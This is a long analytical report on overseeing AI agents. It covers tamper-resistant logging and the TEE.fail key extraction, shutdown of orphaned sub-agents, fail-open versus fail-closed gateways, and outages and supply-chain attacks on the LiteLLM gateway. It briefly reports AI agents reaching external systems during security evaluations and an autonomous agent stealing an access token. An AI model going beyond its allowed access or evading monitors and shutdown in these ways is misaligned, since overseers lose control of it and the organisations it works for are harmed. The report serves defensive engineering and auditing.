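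Bharti owns mcpindex.ai, a paid service that scans MCP servers, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The main figures are easy to check because Bharti released the data and code. The figures about the scanner itself are not easy to check, but they are more believable because they are unflattering. Of the scanner's 18,543 current verdicts, 747 (4%) applied to descriptions no longer in the registry. About half of those verdicts were already out of date when issued, because the scanner was working from an old copy.

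Both studies are about what the registry advertises, in descriptions of at most 100 characters, and neither examined what the tools did. To check whether the refund tool is still the one the company approved, an auditor needs a fingerprint of the tool definitions that the server actually returns. Kraishan suggests that applications remember a server's host and a fingerprint of its package from the first use, and warn the user if either changes. A gateway could do the same for a whole company, and could also fingerprint the tool definitions. This wouldn't reveal a server that kept its definitions but changed what it did with the data.

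### Servers that can't tell who is calling

Padilla tested running MCP servers in four rounds in July 2026. Padilla's software gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, confirmed 640 servers on the public internet, and tested 414 of them. Of these, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, the standard that lets a server give each user and application a separate token.

Some of the servers without OAuth asked for a fixed key instead, so they weren't open to everyone. In the one round that counted completely open servers, 106 of 464, or about 23%, offered tools to callers with no credential. The 91.8% is also probably too high for MCP servers in general, because the test excluded servers that returned a login error. The sample is small compared with the roughly 21,000 addresses that the internet-scanning company Censys had found in May, and a single researcher did all the checking.

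Still, the result matters for attribution. If forty companies' agents call a server with the same fixed key, an auditor can't use the server's log to tell them apart and would have to identify the agent from the caller's application or gateway.

An investigator who arrives a week after an incident may also find that the server and its log are gone. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded on 24 July. Padilla thinks most of these were temporary deployments, such as test versions that developers start and then discard. The company that made the call therefore needs to keep its own full record.

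### Whose word a log is

Even if the shop keeps full records, the auditor has to decide whether to believe them. Siddique explains that anyone who controls a machine can read and change an ordinary program running on it, so the auditor can trust a log only as much as they trust whoever keeps it. A shop that wanted to hide a bad refund could delete the entry, or alter the logging program so that it never wrote one.

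Digital signatures help only a little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that each company sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature proves that the company vouched for the record, which makes it harder for the company to change its account later, but the paper notes that it doesn't prove the action happened. Publishing a fingerprint of the log has the same weakness, because the entries can be false from the start.

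Some processors offer a stronger guarantee. They contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs inside. The chip can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running there. Siddique's open-source project, cMCP, uses this to check tool calls:

1. The gateway program starts in the protected area, and the chip takes a fingerprint of the program and of the company's written policy.
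2. The chip signs a statement with these fingerprints, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
4. The gateway adds the call and its decision to a protected chain of entries, from which it produces a signed record.
5. An auditor checks the signatures against the manufacturer's published keys, and compares the fingerprints with those of the program and policy that the company was supposed to use.

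If the shop had secretly replaced a policy that holds refunds above €100 with one that allows everything, the policy's fingerprint wouldn't match. The auditor could discover the swap without relying on anyone at the shop.

Siddique is open about most of the guarantee's limits. The record shows which policy ran, but not whether the policy was a good one. As of July 2026 it covered only the gateway, so it could show that the gateway allowed a €45 refund, but not that the tool server requested €45 from the payment company. Calls that bypassed the gateway don't appear in it. The project was still a developer preview, and by default it signed one record per session rather than one per call.

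Physical access is a more serious problem. Siddique reports that an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation signing keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key could sign a false statement that the approved program had been running. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so attestation still protects against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator without that access.

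But if the shop keeps the gateway on a computer in its back office, the people the auditor has reason to doubt can open the computer's case. If the shop rented a machine from a cloud company instead, its own staff could no longer get at the hardware. That would make the record more trustworthy, but the auditor would have to trust the cloud company's staff, and thousands of other firms may be relying on the same staff.

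A genuine record can also be incomplete. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests for cases where a model had reached real systems. It missed one from January and found it only after going back to sessions the review had left out. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, concludes from this that an audit is only as credible as its coverage. An auditor should therefore ask how the company knows its records are complete, which is a harder question than whether they are authentic. One way to test this is to make some calls in secret and check whether they appear in the log.

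### Alerts on which nobody has to act

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached external systems during a security evaluation, after shared internal services had carried messages between agents that were supposed to work separately. According to Raftari, earlier warning signs did not trigger a stop.

A company can have excellent monitoring without having decided who must respond to the problems it finds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to a tool, and undo actions that aren't yet final. Without that authority, they can approve what an agent does but can do little when something goes wrong.

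An employee with the authority to halt profitable work may still hesitate to do so on a suspicion, for fear of being blamed for a false alarm. A company can reduce that pressure by deciding in advance what will cause a stop. The shop could set its gateway to block all refunds once they exceed €1,000 in an hour, until a manager lifts the block. The refunds would stay blocked even if nobody read the alert. If the rule fires wrongly once a month and a manager takes an hour each time to lift the block, refunds are wrongly blocked for about twelve hours a year. Without the rule, a faulty agent could pay out thousands of euros in one night.

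For cases that need judgement, the framework recommends giving reviewers known errors and measuring how many they catch. An auditor could plant 50 wrong refunds among a week's real ones, then record how many the staff stopped and how long they took. The auditor would learn more about oversight this way than by spending the same week reading logs.

### Stopping an agent that has started others

Many agents work by starting other agents. A coordinator might divide the shop's monthly accounts among five sub-agents, each of which starts four more. If someone shuts down only the coordinator, the other 25 can keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls such agents orphaned, and warns that they may carry on invisibly with nobody in charge of them. It proposes three controls:

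| Control | How it works | What it can miss | What it can disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive shutdown | the coordinator passes the order to stop to its sub-agents | agents that never receive the order | useful work by healthy sub-agents |
| Time limit | each agent stops by itself after a set period | anything that an agent does before the limit | long jobs that are going well |
| Caps | the platform limits the number of sub-agents, their calls and the resources they use | harm below the cap | legitimate work at busy times |

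Recursive shutdown is the most direct of these, but it works fully only if every order to stop gets through. If each order has a 99% chance of arriving, the chance that all 25 sub-agents stop is 0.99^25, or about 78%. When an order to one of the five fails to arrive, the four agents below it also keep running.

It also assumes that the coordinator can still give orders, which it can't do if it has crashed. Ordinary monitoring might not reveal the orphaned sub-agents. Under a heartbeat rule like the one in the Agent Status Protocol, the overseer would learn that the coordinator had stopped sending heartbeats, but the sub-agents would keep sending theirs on time and would look healthy.

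Time limits are a good backstop because they work without anyone ordering the agent to stop, but they can be slow. With a 30-minute limit, an orphan that makes ten calls a minute could make up to 300 more calls before it stopped. A cap of 50 calls per agent would stop it sooner, but would also end any legitimate job that needs more than 50.

A gateway could cut off orphaned sub-agents by refusing their calls. MCP has had no sessions since July 2026, so the operator can't close a session and the gateway has to refuse each call individually. To do that, the gateway must be able to identify which agents the coordinator started, but MCP lacks agent IDs that link each sub-agent to its coordinator.

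Withdrawing a permission can fail in a similar way if the agent checks its authority only at the start of a task. In an example from the framework, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent never checks again and closes the deal above the new limit. It should have confirmed its authority immediately before committing. Once the deal closes, the seller may already be shipping the goods, and the buyer can't cancel alone. A cooling-off period before such deals become final would leave time to step in.

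All of this is easiest inside one company. Companies that have agreed on common rules can require one another to pass on orders to stop. According to the framework, no party can enforce a shutdown on everyone on the open internet. The operator of a common layer can stop agents that need the layer, but not an agent that has its own computing power and another way to reach its tools.

### What else a switch can stop

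An operator's switch can also stop far more than anyone intended, as happened in a 2025 case that did not involve AI agents.

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions that covered Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with Russian owners. Microsoft suspended its services to the company within about ten days. Rediff (2025) reported that these included email and the messaging service Teams. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing, and the court closed the case because the immediate complaint had been resolved.

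The suspension cut off Nayara's email and, according to a statement from Nayara reported by S&P Global, restricted the company's access to its own data and proprietary tools. Rediff, another email provider, filled in with a basic service. But according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions*, Rediff couldn't recover the old messages and files that Nayara had stored with Microsoft.

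There is no good evidence that the wider effects were serious, though they could have been, since Nayara had about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. Nayara did cut back refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions, not to the loss of email.

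It also isn't clear that the sanctions required Microsoft to act. Nayara said that Microsoft suspended the services based solely on its own interpretation of the sanctions. For some days, an American company's reading of a European rule determined whether an Indian refinery had those services. Metro Vaartha's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* reports that, after restoring them, Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about keeping them running. The case ended before the court had to decide who was right.

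A company whose agents, staff logins and logs all depend on one operator could be in the same position. Suppose the operator suspends the furniture shop's whole account because one agent is misbehaving. The shop's staff can no longer log in to control its other agents or read the records that would show what went wrong. The misbehaving agent might still carry on if it runs on the shop's own computer and has a separate key to the payment system.

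A switch that revokes only one agent's credentials would avoid much of this, and so would keeping a copy of the logs with a different company. Neither deals with work that was half finished when the agent was stopped. An agent that had sent a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded might pay the customer again when the service came back.

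## When the shared monitoring or policy layer is itself what fails

Nayara lost its email because Microsoft chose to suspend the account, but a shared service can also cut off its customers by accident. Three large outages in 2024 and 2025 began in components that protect or check other systems, while those systems were working normally. None involved AI agents, but the components did much the same job as a gateway that screens agents' tool calls.

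### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early in startup. This lets it detect every new process and block malicious ones, but a crash in the kernel takes down the whole computer.

Updates to Falcon's program code go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Many detection rules arrive separately from the cloud as data files, so that CrowdStrike can respond to a new attack technique without changing the program.

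CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch that dated from February. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that specified the 21st field. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

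A validator had checked the file before release, but it was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. The earlier tests had used wildcards too.

The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crippled millions of Windows devices, and Microsoft estimated the number at about 8.5 million. Machines running Linux or macOS kept working because, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains, they don't use the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But a computer that crashes while starting up often can't download a replacement, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

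The company then corrected the validator and made the program check that a value exists before reading it. It also began releasing such rules in stages and gave customers more control over when and where they receive them.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud checks whether each request to its interfaces is authorised and within the customer's policies and quotas. The central program in this check, Service Control, has a separate copy and database in each region, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full. But the policy data in those databases replicates around the world almost instantly, because quotas apply globally.

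On 29 May Google added a quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. Nothing went wrong, since no existing policy used the new code. On 12 June someone inserted a policy change that contained blank fields. The change reached every region within seconds, and each copy of Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had a "red-button" for turning off the new check, but rolling it out everywhere took until about 40 minutes after the incident began. Most regions then recovered. In one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Service Control didn't make each copy wait a random and increasing time before retrying, which is the usual protection against this kind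 of overload.

Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) collects Google's status updates, which list more than 70 affected cloud products, as well as Gmail and other office software. The affected products included the services for identity, logging and monitoring, and the interface to Google's Gemini models. An agent that depended on Google for all four could have lost its model and its login at the same time as its overseers lost their view of it. The *Incident Review* (2025) from GitLab, one of the affected customers, reports 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption, with some services completely down.

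Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud.

Google promised to roll out policy data gradually, to keep new features off by default, and to divide Service Control into modules that fail open, so that a broken check no longer blocks requests. Failing open is sensible for quotas, where the worst result is usually that a customer uses too much, but it would be far more dangerous for authorisation, where skipping the check could give an unauthorised user access.

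### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and one of its products scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads a list of features from a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to its whole network.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions led to duplicate entries in the file listing the features used by Cloudflare's bot-management model. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the model normally used about 60 features and that the new file exceeded the software's limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked people. ThousandEyes (2025), which measures networks from outside, also found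 that the errors arose when the bot-management feature was evaluating requests.

The database change reached the servers gradually, so for a while some files were good and others bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on Turnstile, another Cloudflare checking service, which had also failed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, but the last services weren't restored until 17:06 UTC, over two and a half hours later. Cloudflare didn't count the affected websites, but called the outage its worst since 2019.

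A second outage, on 5 December, began while Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It released the protection gradually, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. Engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch, using a system that updates every server within seconds. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's newer software, written in another programming language, didn't have the bug.

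That is a concern for anyone who plans to control agents with a shared switch, because the engineers followed the standard procedure and the switch had worked in earlier incidents.

### Slow code and fast data

| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Cloudflare, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the component examined | activity on each computer | requests to Google's interfaces | requests to customers' websites |
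| The bad data | a rule that used a 21st field | a policy with blank fields | a list with duplicate entries |
| The weakness in the program | it read a value that didn't exist | it couldn't handle blanks | it crashed above 200 features |
| How the data spread | without staged release | worldwide in seconds | across the network in minutes |
| Recovery | about 99% of sensors after ten days | up to 2 h 40 min for the core service | about three hours for most traffic |

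All three companies released program code carefully but released data much faster. The data determined which parts of the code ran, so a new file could do as much damage as a new program. Google's gradual release of the code didn't help because the dangerous part didn't run until the policy arrived two weeks later.

The crashes also did unusual harm because Falcon had kernel privileges, and because requests had to pass through Service Control or Cloudflare's software to continue.

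An AI gateway has many of the same features. It is in the path of tool calls, often holds credentials, and applies rules that its operator may change every day. tianpan.co's *The AI Gateway Is the SPOF Nobody Named* (2026), a software engineering commentary, points out that companies install gateways partly to switch to another model provider when one fails. If the gateway itself fails, it can't make that switch.

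An overseer would want the fast route for data if, for example, a web page were tricking agents into sending refunds to a thief. *Code Orange* (2026), which describes Cloudflare's repairs, says that a customer's new security rule reaches 90% of the company's servers within seconds. But any route that fast can also deliver a faulty block to every gateway in seconds, unless something tests the block on the way.

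### Failing open and failing closed

Suppose a gateway sends each tool call to a separate screening service and waits half a second for an answer. If no answer comes, a gateway that fails open forwards the call, and one that fails closed refuses it. If a thousand firms use the same screening service and it stops responding, all their agents run unscreened or all of them stop, depending on how the gateways are set.

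If the gateway's own program crashes, calls normally stop, even if the gateway is set to fail open. Calls can then continue only if someone has already built another route to the tools, and the gateway doesn't log calls on that route.

Failing closed reduces availability even when the agents and the screening service are both reliable. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are available at once 99.8% of the time, so users lose access to the agents for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026) makes this point and adds that few companies plan capacity for the guardrail as they would for the product.

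Which choice is better depends on what the agent can do. Let *d* be the share of calls that are harmful and that screening would have stopped, *L* the loss from each of them, and *B* the cost of refusing a legitimate call. Failing open costs *dL* per call on average, and failing closed costs (1 − *d*)*B*. Failing open is therefore cheaper when

*d* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a hospital agent books appointments. If a refused booking costs €5 of a receptionist's time and a wrong one costs €50 to fix, failing open is cheaper as long as fewer than about 9% of calls are harmful. For an agent that can move money, a delayed payment might also cost €5, but a fraudulent one might cost €20,000, so failing open is cheaper only if fewer than one call in about 4,000 is harmful. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, the hospital's gateway should fail open and the payment gateway should fail closed.

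These figures are invented, and a shared outage changes them. If the booking agents stop at every hospital in a city, receptionists can't keep up and *B* rises, which strengthens the case for failing open. But an attacker who learns that thousands of gateways have stopped screening will try to use the gap, so *d* rises as well, and for payments the increase could be ruinous.

The choice can also differ between tools one agent uses. The hospital's agent may need to keep moving appointments, but it should not be able to send patient records to an outside address without screening. According to tianpan.co, failing open in health care can break a legal requirement if the filter is meant to enforce one. A gateway that reads the tool's name from MCP's headers could apply a tool-specific rule by itself while the screening service is down.

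Attackers can exploit a gateway whether it fails open or closed. If it fails open, they can get harmful calls through by overloading the screening service. If it fails closed, they can do damage just by causing blocks, as tianpan.co notes.

People may also bypass a closed gateway. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected organisations, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services, and whether anyone planned to undo the emergency changes. Similarly, if a firm's agents stop for a day, employees could paste customer data into whatever AI service still works.

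### Falling back on people

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, itself an AI model, reviews risky actions before they run. Anthropic made this mode the default for most subscription plans in August 2026, so many agents now depend on the same classifier.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a session starts in manual mode, where the user approves actions, if auto mode isn't available. A copy of the documentation also includes a separate message for temporary classifier outages, when auto mode "cannot determine the safety" of an action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, decisions go back to the user.

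Users aren't very good at catching dangerous commands in permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

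If those rates held during an outage, returning to manual approval would let through about 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands instead of about 110, and this would happen to every affected user at once. The real difference may be smaller, because this is a company's study of its own product, and people have less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Still, human approval is a much weaker fallback than it looks if it means clicking "approve" dozens of times a day.

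A better fallback would give people fewer decisions to make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, as do calls to a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search. During an outage, a gateway could allow the equivalent calls, refuse irreversible ones, and leave few enough for a person to review properly.

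### What the remedies cost

Staged rollout is the most effective measure against faults like these, but it delays protection. Suppose a hosted gateway serves 400 shops and its operator has a new rule against an attack that is under way. The operator sends the rule to 4 shops immediately, 36 more at 30 minutes, 160 more at one hour, and the last 200 at 90 minutes. The shops' combined wait for protection is 478 shop-hours.

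But if the rule is broken and goes to everyone at once, all 400 shops might be down for three hours, a total of 1,200 shop-hours. If the operator catches the fault in the first half-hour of a staged release, the total is only 2 shop-hours. If an hour without protection is as bad as an hour of outage, a staged release is better only when the rule has more than about a 40% chance of being broken. If an hour without protection is a hundredth as bad, because few shops meet the attack in any given hour, a staged release is better when that chance is above about 0.4%.

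Operators should release most rules in stages and reserve an instant route for rules that block very fast-spreading attacks. It is hard to keep other changes off that route. In December, Cloudflare released an urgent protection gradually but used the instant route to turn off an internal tool, a change that could have waited.

Staging also works only if operators notice the fault. Crashes are easy to see, but a faulty rule that lets every call through produces no errors and may make the service look faster. An operator would need to send some forbidden calls at each stage to confirm that the gateway still refuses them.

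Running separate copies of a shared layer makes it less uniform, and it helps only if the copies' data are separate too. Google had a copy of Service Control in every region, and one policy change brought down all of them. Cloudflare now runs independent copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates the free customers first. It started more than 50 releases of one system this way in one week, so gradual releases can still be frequent. But free customers are the first exposed to any fault in a change, and investigators have to establish which version of a rule applied to each customer at the time.

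In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), Kanish Manuja, a principal engineer at the communications company Twilio, made a similar recommendation for agents, which is that a company can set rules centrally while its teams run separate gateways. This removes the single gateway as a point of failure, but it doesn't protect against a bad central rule unless the gateways receive the rule at different times.

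Validating a file before release adds little delay, since a computer can check it in moments. The main weakness, as CrowdStrike's failure shows, is that the validator can be built on the same mistaken assumption as the program. Running the file in a real copy of the program is a stronger test, but it may still miss the input that triggers a failure, so the program should also reject bad data without crashing.

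When a new configuration is bad, Cloudflare's approach is to "fail stale": the program keeps using the last good configuration, and chooses between failing open and failing closed only if there isn't one. This would probably have prevented most of the harm in November. An old rule file screens most calls as well as it did before, but it can't stop the attack the new file was meant to block, and it doesn't help when the machines are down.

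A **degraded mode** needs testing under realistic conditions, because it can work at first and then fail. In a separate incident on 18 July 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with its control system and kept running in a fail-open state, which at first didn't affect customers. According to Google's account, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), the network's layout changed eleven minutes after engineers found the cause, the system couldn't adjust the routes properly, and traffic became congested.

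During the outages, Cloudflare's security tools kept its own engineers from the systems they needed. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026. A drill for an AI gateway might involve stopping the screening service for an hour and recording which calls still go through. Backup access also adds risk, because each route is another one to guard against intruders.

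The repairs can also cause outages. Cloudflare (2026) reports that an attempt to automate a risky manual task, part of the same programme to make the network safer, caused a failure on 20 February 2026.

### Have AI gateways failed in this way?

The case against a common AI oversight layer relies heavily on these outages, and applying evidence from web traffic to AI agents is an inference. People study these outages because they were severe, so they don't show how often such layers fail, and nobody knows how many attacks the same fast updates stopped.

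An AI gateway can be a single point of failure. Latitude (2025), which runs one, lost all customer traffic through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes on 30 May 2025, though this was because a surge of requests overloaded it, not because of a bad rule.

The documented cases from 2026 are less direct:

| Date | What happened | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | GitLab's AI gateway in one region was slow or failing for over four hours | the cause was the model provider |
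| 24 April | a faulty gateway setting took down Lucidworks' whole platform for about eight minutes | the same mechanism, in a general gateway |
| 23 July | automatic protection against traffic floods disrupted OpenAI's services | a protective system did the harm, but in the network |
| 17 November | some US users of Cisco's AI guardrail service couldn't get responses in its policy tool | a minor fault, resolved in under an hour |

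Lucidworks' *SaaS Platform Service Routing Disruption* (2026) is the clearest match for the mechanism. Engineers withdrew the change three minutes after releasing it, which kept the outage short. GitLab's *Apdex SLO violation for inference_anthropic in asia-northeast1* (2026) shows how easily an outage at an AI provider can look like a gateway failure. Cisco's status page entry (2026) concerns a tool for working on policies, and that tool can fail while screening continues.

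OpenAI (2026) reports that in the July incident, ChatGPT and other services had begun to recover from a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider when the provider's automatic defences disrupted them again. Full recovery took about three more hours. Image-moderation requests were among those affected, so a fault in one protective system interfered with another.

None of these cases shows a bad rule stopping agents at many firms, or an outage leaving them unscreened. Attackers have also used a protective tool against its users, when they attacked the LiteLLM gateway through a compromised security scanner, but that was a break-in rather than a fault in the tool.

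The lack of a close match is weak evidence that AI gateways are safer. Many serve a single company, which limits the damage from a failure but also gives the company little reason to publish an account of it. The record is probably least complete for gateways that fail open, because the agents keep working and customers notice nothing. The operator may learn of the failure only if someone was counting the calls that should have been refused, whereas users complain within minutes when a gateway fails closed.

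## Whether shared software spreads compromises faster than fixes

A firm that runs its own gateway doesn't depend on a hosting company for it, but it usually installs the same program as thousands of other firms. New versions, including repairs, come from a public registry. An attacker who can publish under the program's name can reach all those firms through that registry. In 2026 attackers twice published under the name of LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway.

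### What a gateway keeps in one place

LiteLLM is an open-source Python gateway between a firm's applications and AI models. Applications send it requests in one format, and it passes each request to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a model on the firm's own machines. It also keeps logs and enforces budgets. Because it needs a key for each provider, the gateway holds the most valuable keys in a firm's AI system, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. Its logs can contain keys too. LiteLLM's published incident reports include a March 2026 bug that could copy keys in plain text into a firm's logs and traces if the firm used certain custom guardrails.

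According to pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026), developers and their build systems downloaded LiteLLM about 97 million times in the 30 days to mid-November. Many users never chose it but got it automatically when they installed an agent framework or another package. In March, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 dependent packages in the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software.

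### How a security scanner exposed the publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security. Trivy checks software for known weaknesses, so many developers run it automatically whenever they build a release. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a privileged access token from the Trivy project in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and some of the stolen access still worked.

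On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, a site where many firms store and build their code. As a result, even firms that requested an older version of the add-on could get the malicious code.

LiteLLM's build system didn't specify which version of the Trivy scanner to install, so it installed the malicious one. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two further mistakes that made this much worse. Every step of the build ran in the same environment, and that environment contained permanent credentials for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, even though it didn't need them.

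On 24 March the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have bypassed the company's release process. Both versions searched the machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.7 did this only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code, while version 1.82.8 did it whenever Python started, even if nobody on the machine used LiteLLM.

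Engineers discovered the attack because a bug made the attackers' program keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. They traced the crashes to LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) argues that without this bug the theft might have gone on unnoticed.

FutureSearch, an AI research company, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. Its write-up, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), also describes how the owner's account closed a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. It therefore mattered that users could also report the problem to PyPI, which the attackers didn't control.

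### How many people downloaded it

According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the project, which stops people from installing it, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then, the malicious versions had been downloaded over 119,000 times.

That is about 780 downloads a minute. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs automatically took the newest version.

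Other sources give lower counts because they assume a shorter period. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes in PyPI's public data. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) repeats that count, and LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's rate of about 1,020 downloads a minute is higher than PyPI's average, so the shorter period is enough to explain its lower total. PyPI's timing is more credible because it runs the registry and received the reports. If its first report came after 79 minutes, PyPI can't have responded to it within 46.

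Neither number is a count of victims, because both include repeated downloads by build systems, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the gateway code.

SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports a much larger estimate, which mostly concerns Trivy. The security company CloudSEK estimates 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines, and describes this as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification. The pipeline count is also doubtful, because eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that an archive of the stolen data held 433,909 files, and one pipeline can produce many files.

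SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085, or 95%, appeared in the stolen data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. CERT-EU, which handles computer security for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to break into a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

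### One registry, two directions

The malware spread so quickly because it was distributed through a central registry, PyPI. Everyone who installed the newest LiteLLM from PyPI got the malware, as did many people who installed only a package that depended on LiteLLM. Of the 2,337 dependent packages, 88% had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions.

But PyPI could also stop new installs for everyone with one decision, without having to find the affected firms or persuade them to act. If 40 registries had each carried a copy, someone would have had to contact all 40.

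A popular package can get many downloads between the first report of a compromise and the quarantine. Assuming an even rate of 780 downloads a minute, about 62,000 downloads came before the first report and about 56,000 after it. If PyPI had quarantined the package within ten minutes of the report, it could have prevented nearly 50,000 downloads.

PyPI has a faster procedure, in which reports from trusted people carry more weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine. It used this procedure three days later, when the same attackers compromised telnyx, a telephone software package, but the quarantine still came 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload. Automatic quarantine could also let a few mistaken or malicious reporters block a package that thousands of firms need.

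PyPI's quarantine of LiteLLM was justified, but it covered the whole project, so it also blocked the safe versions until PyPI lifted it, which it had done by 20:15 UTC. The quarantine couldn't remove copies people had already installed or recover the keys they had lost. The last record in SOCRadar's data is from 20:09 UTC, about seven hours after the quarantine began, by PyPI's timing.

Attackers can also use stolen keys to start new attacks. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to packages in the JavaScript registry npm, then to the security company Checkmarx, and then to LiteLLM and telnyx, all within nine days. Each later stage reused access or methods from an earlier one. A firm that removed the malicious package but did not replace its publishing keys could have become the next source of malware.

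### The attack in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build, replaced its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones and started signing its releases. In October, an attacker got around these measures by taking over the release system.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains how LiteLLM came to publish a malicious version of its software. On 27 May someone at the company mistakenly put the master key to an internal tool in a public file. The company removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool, which held a GitHub token with full control over the company's code. On 21 October LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published the malicious version.

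A release normally needed approval from an account tied to one physical device in the office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish fixes more often. This made it easier to release malware, because the attacker had stolen the tokens of two engineers. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway, but they think the two tokens made the attack harder to notice.

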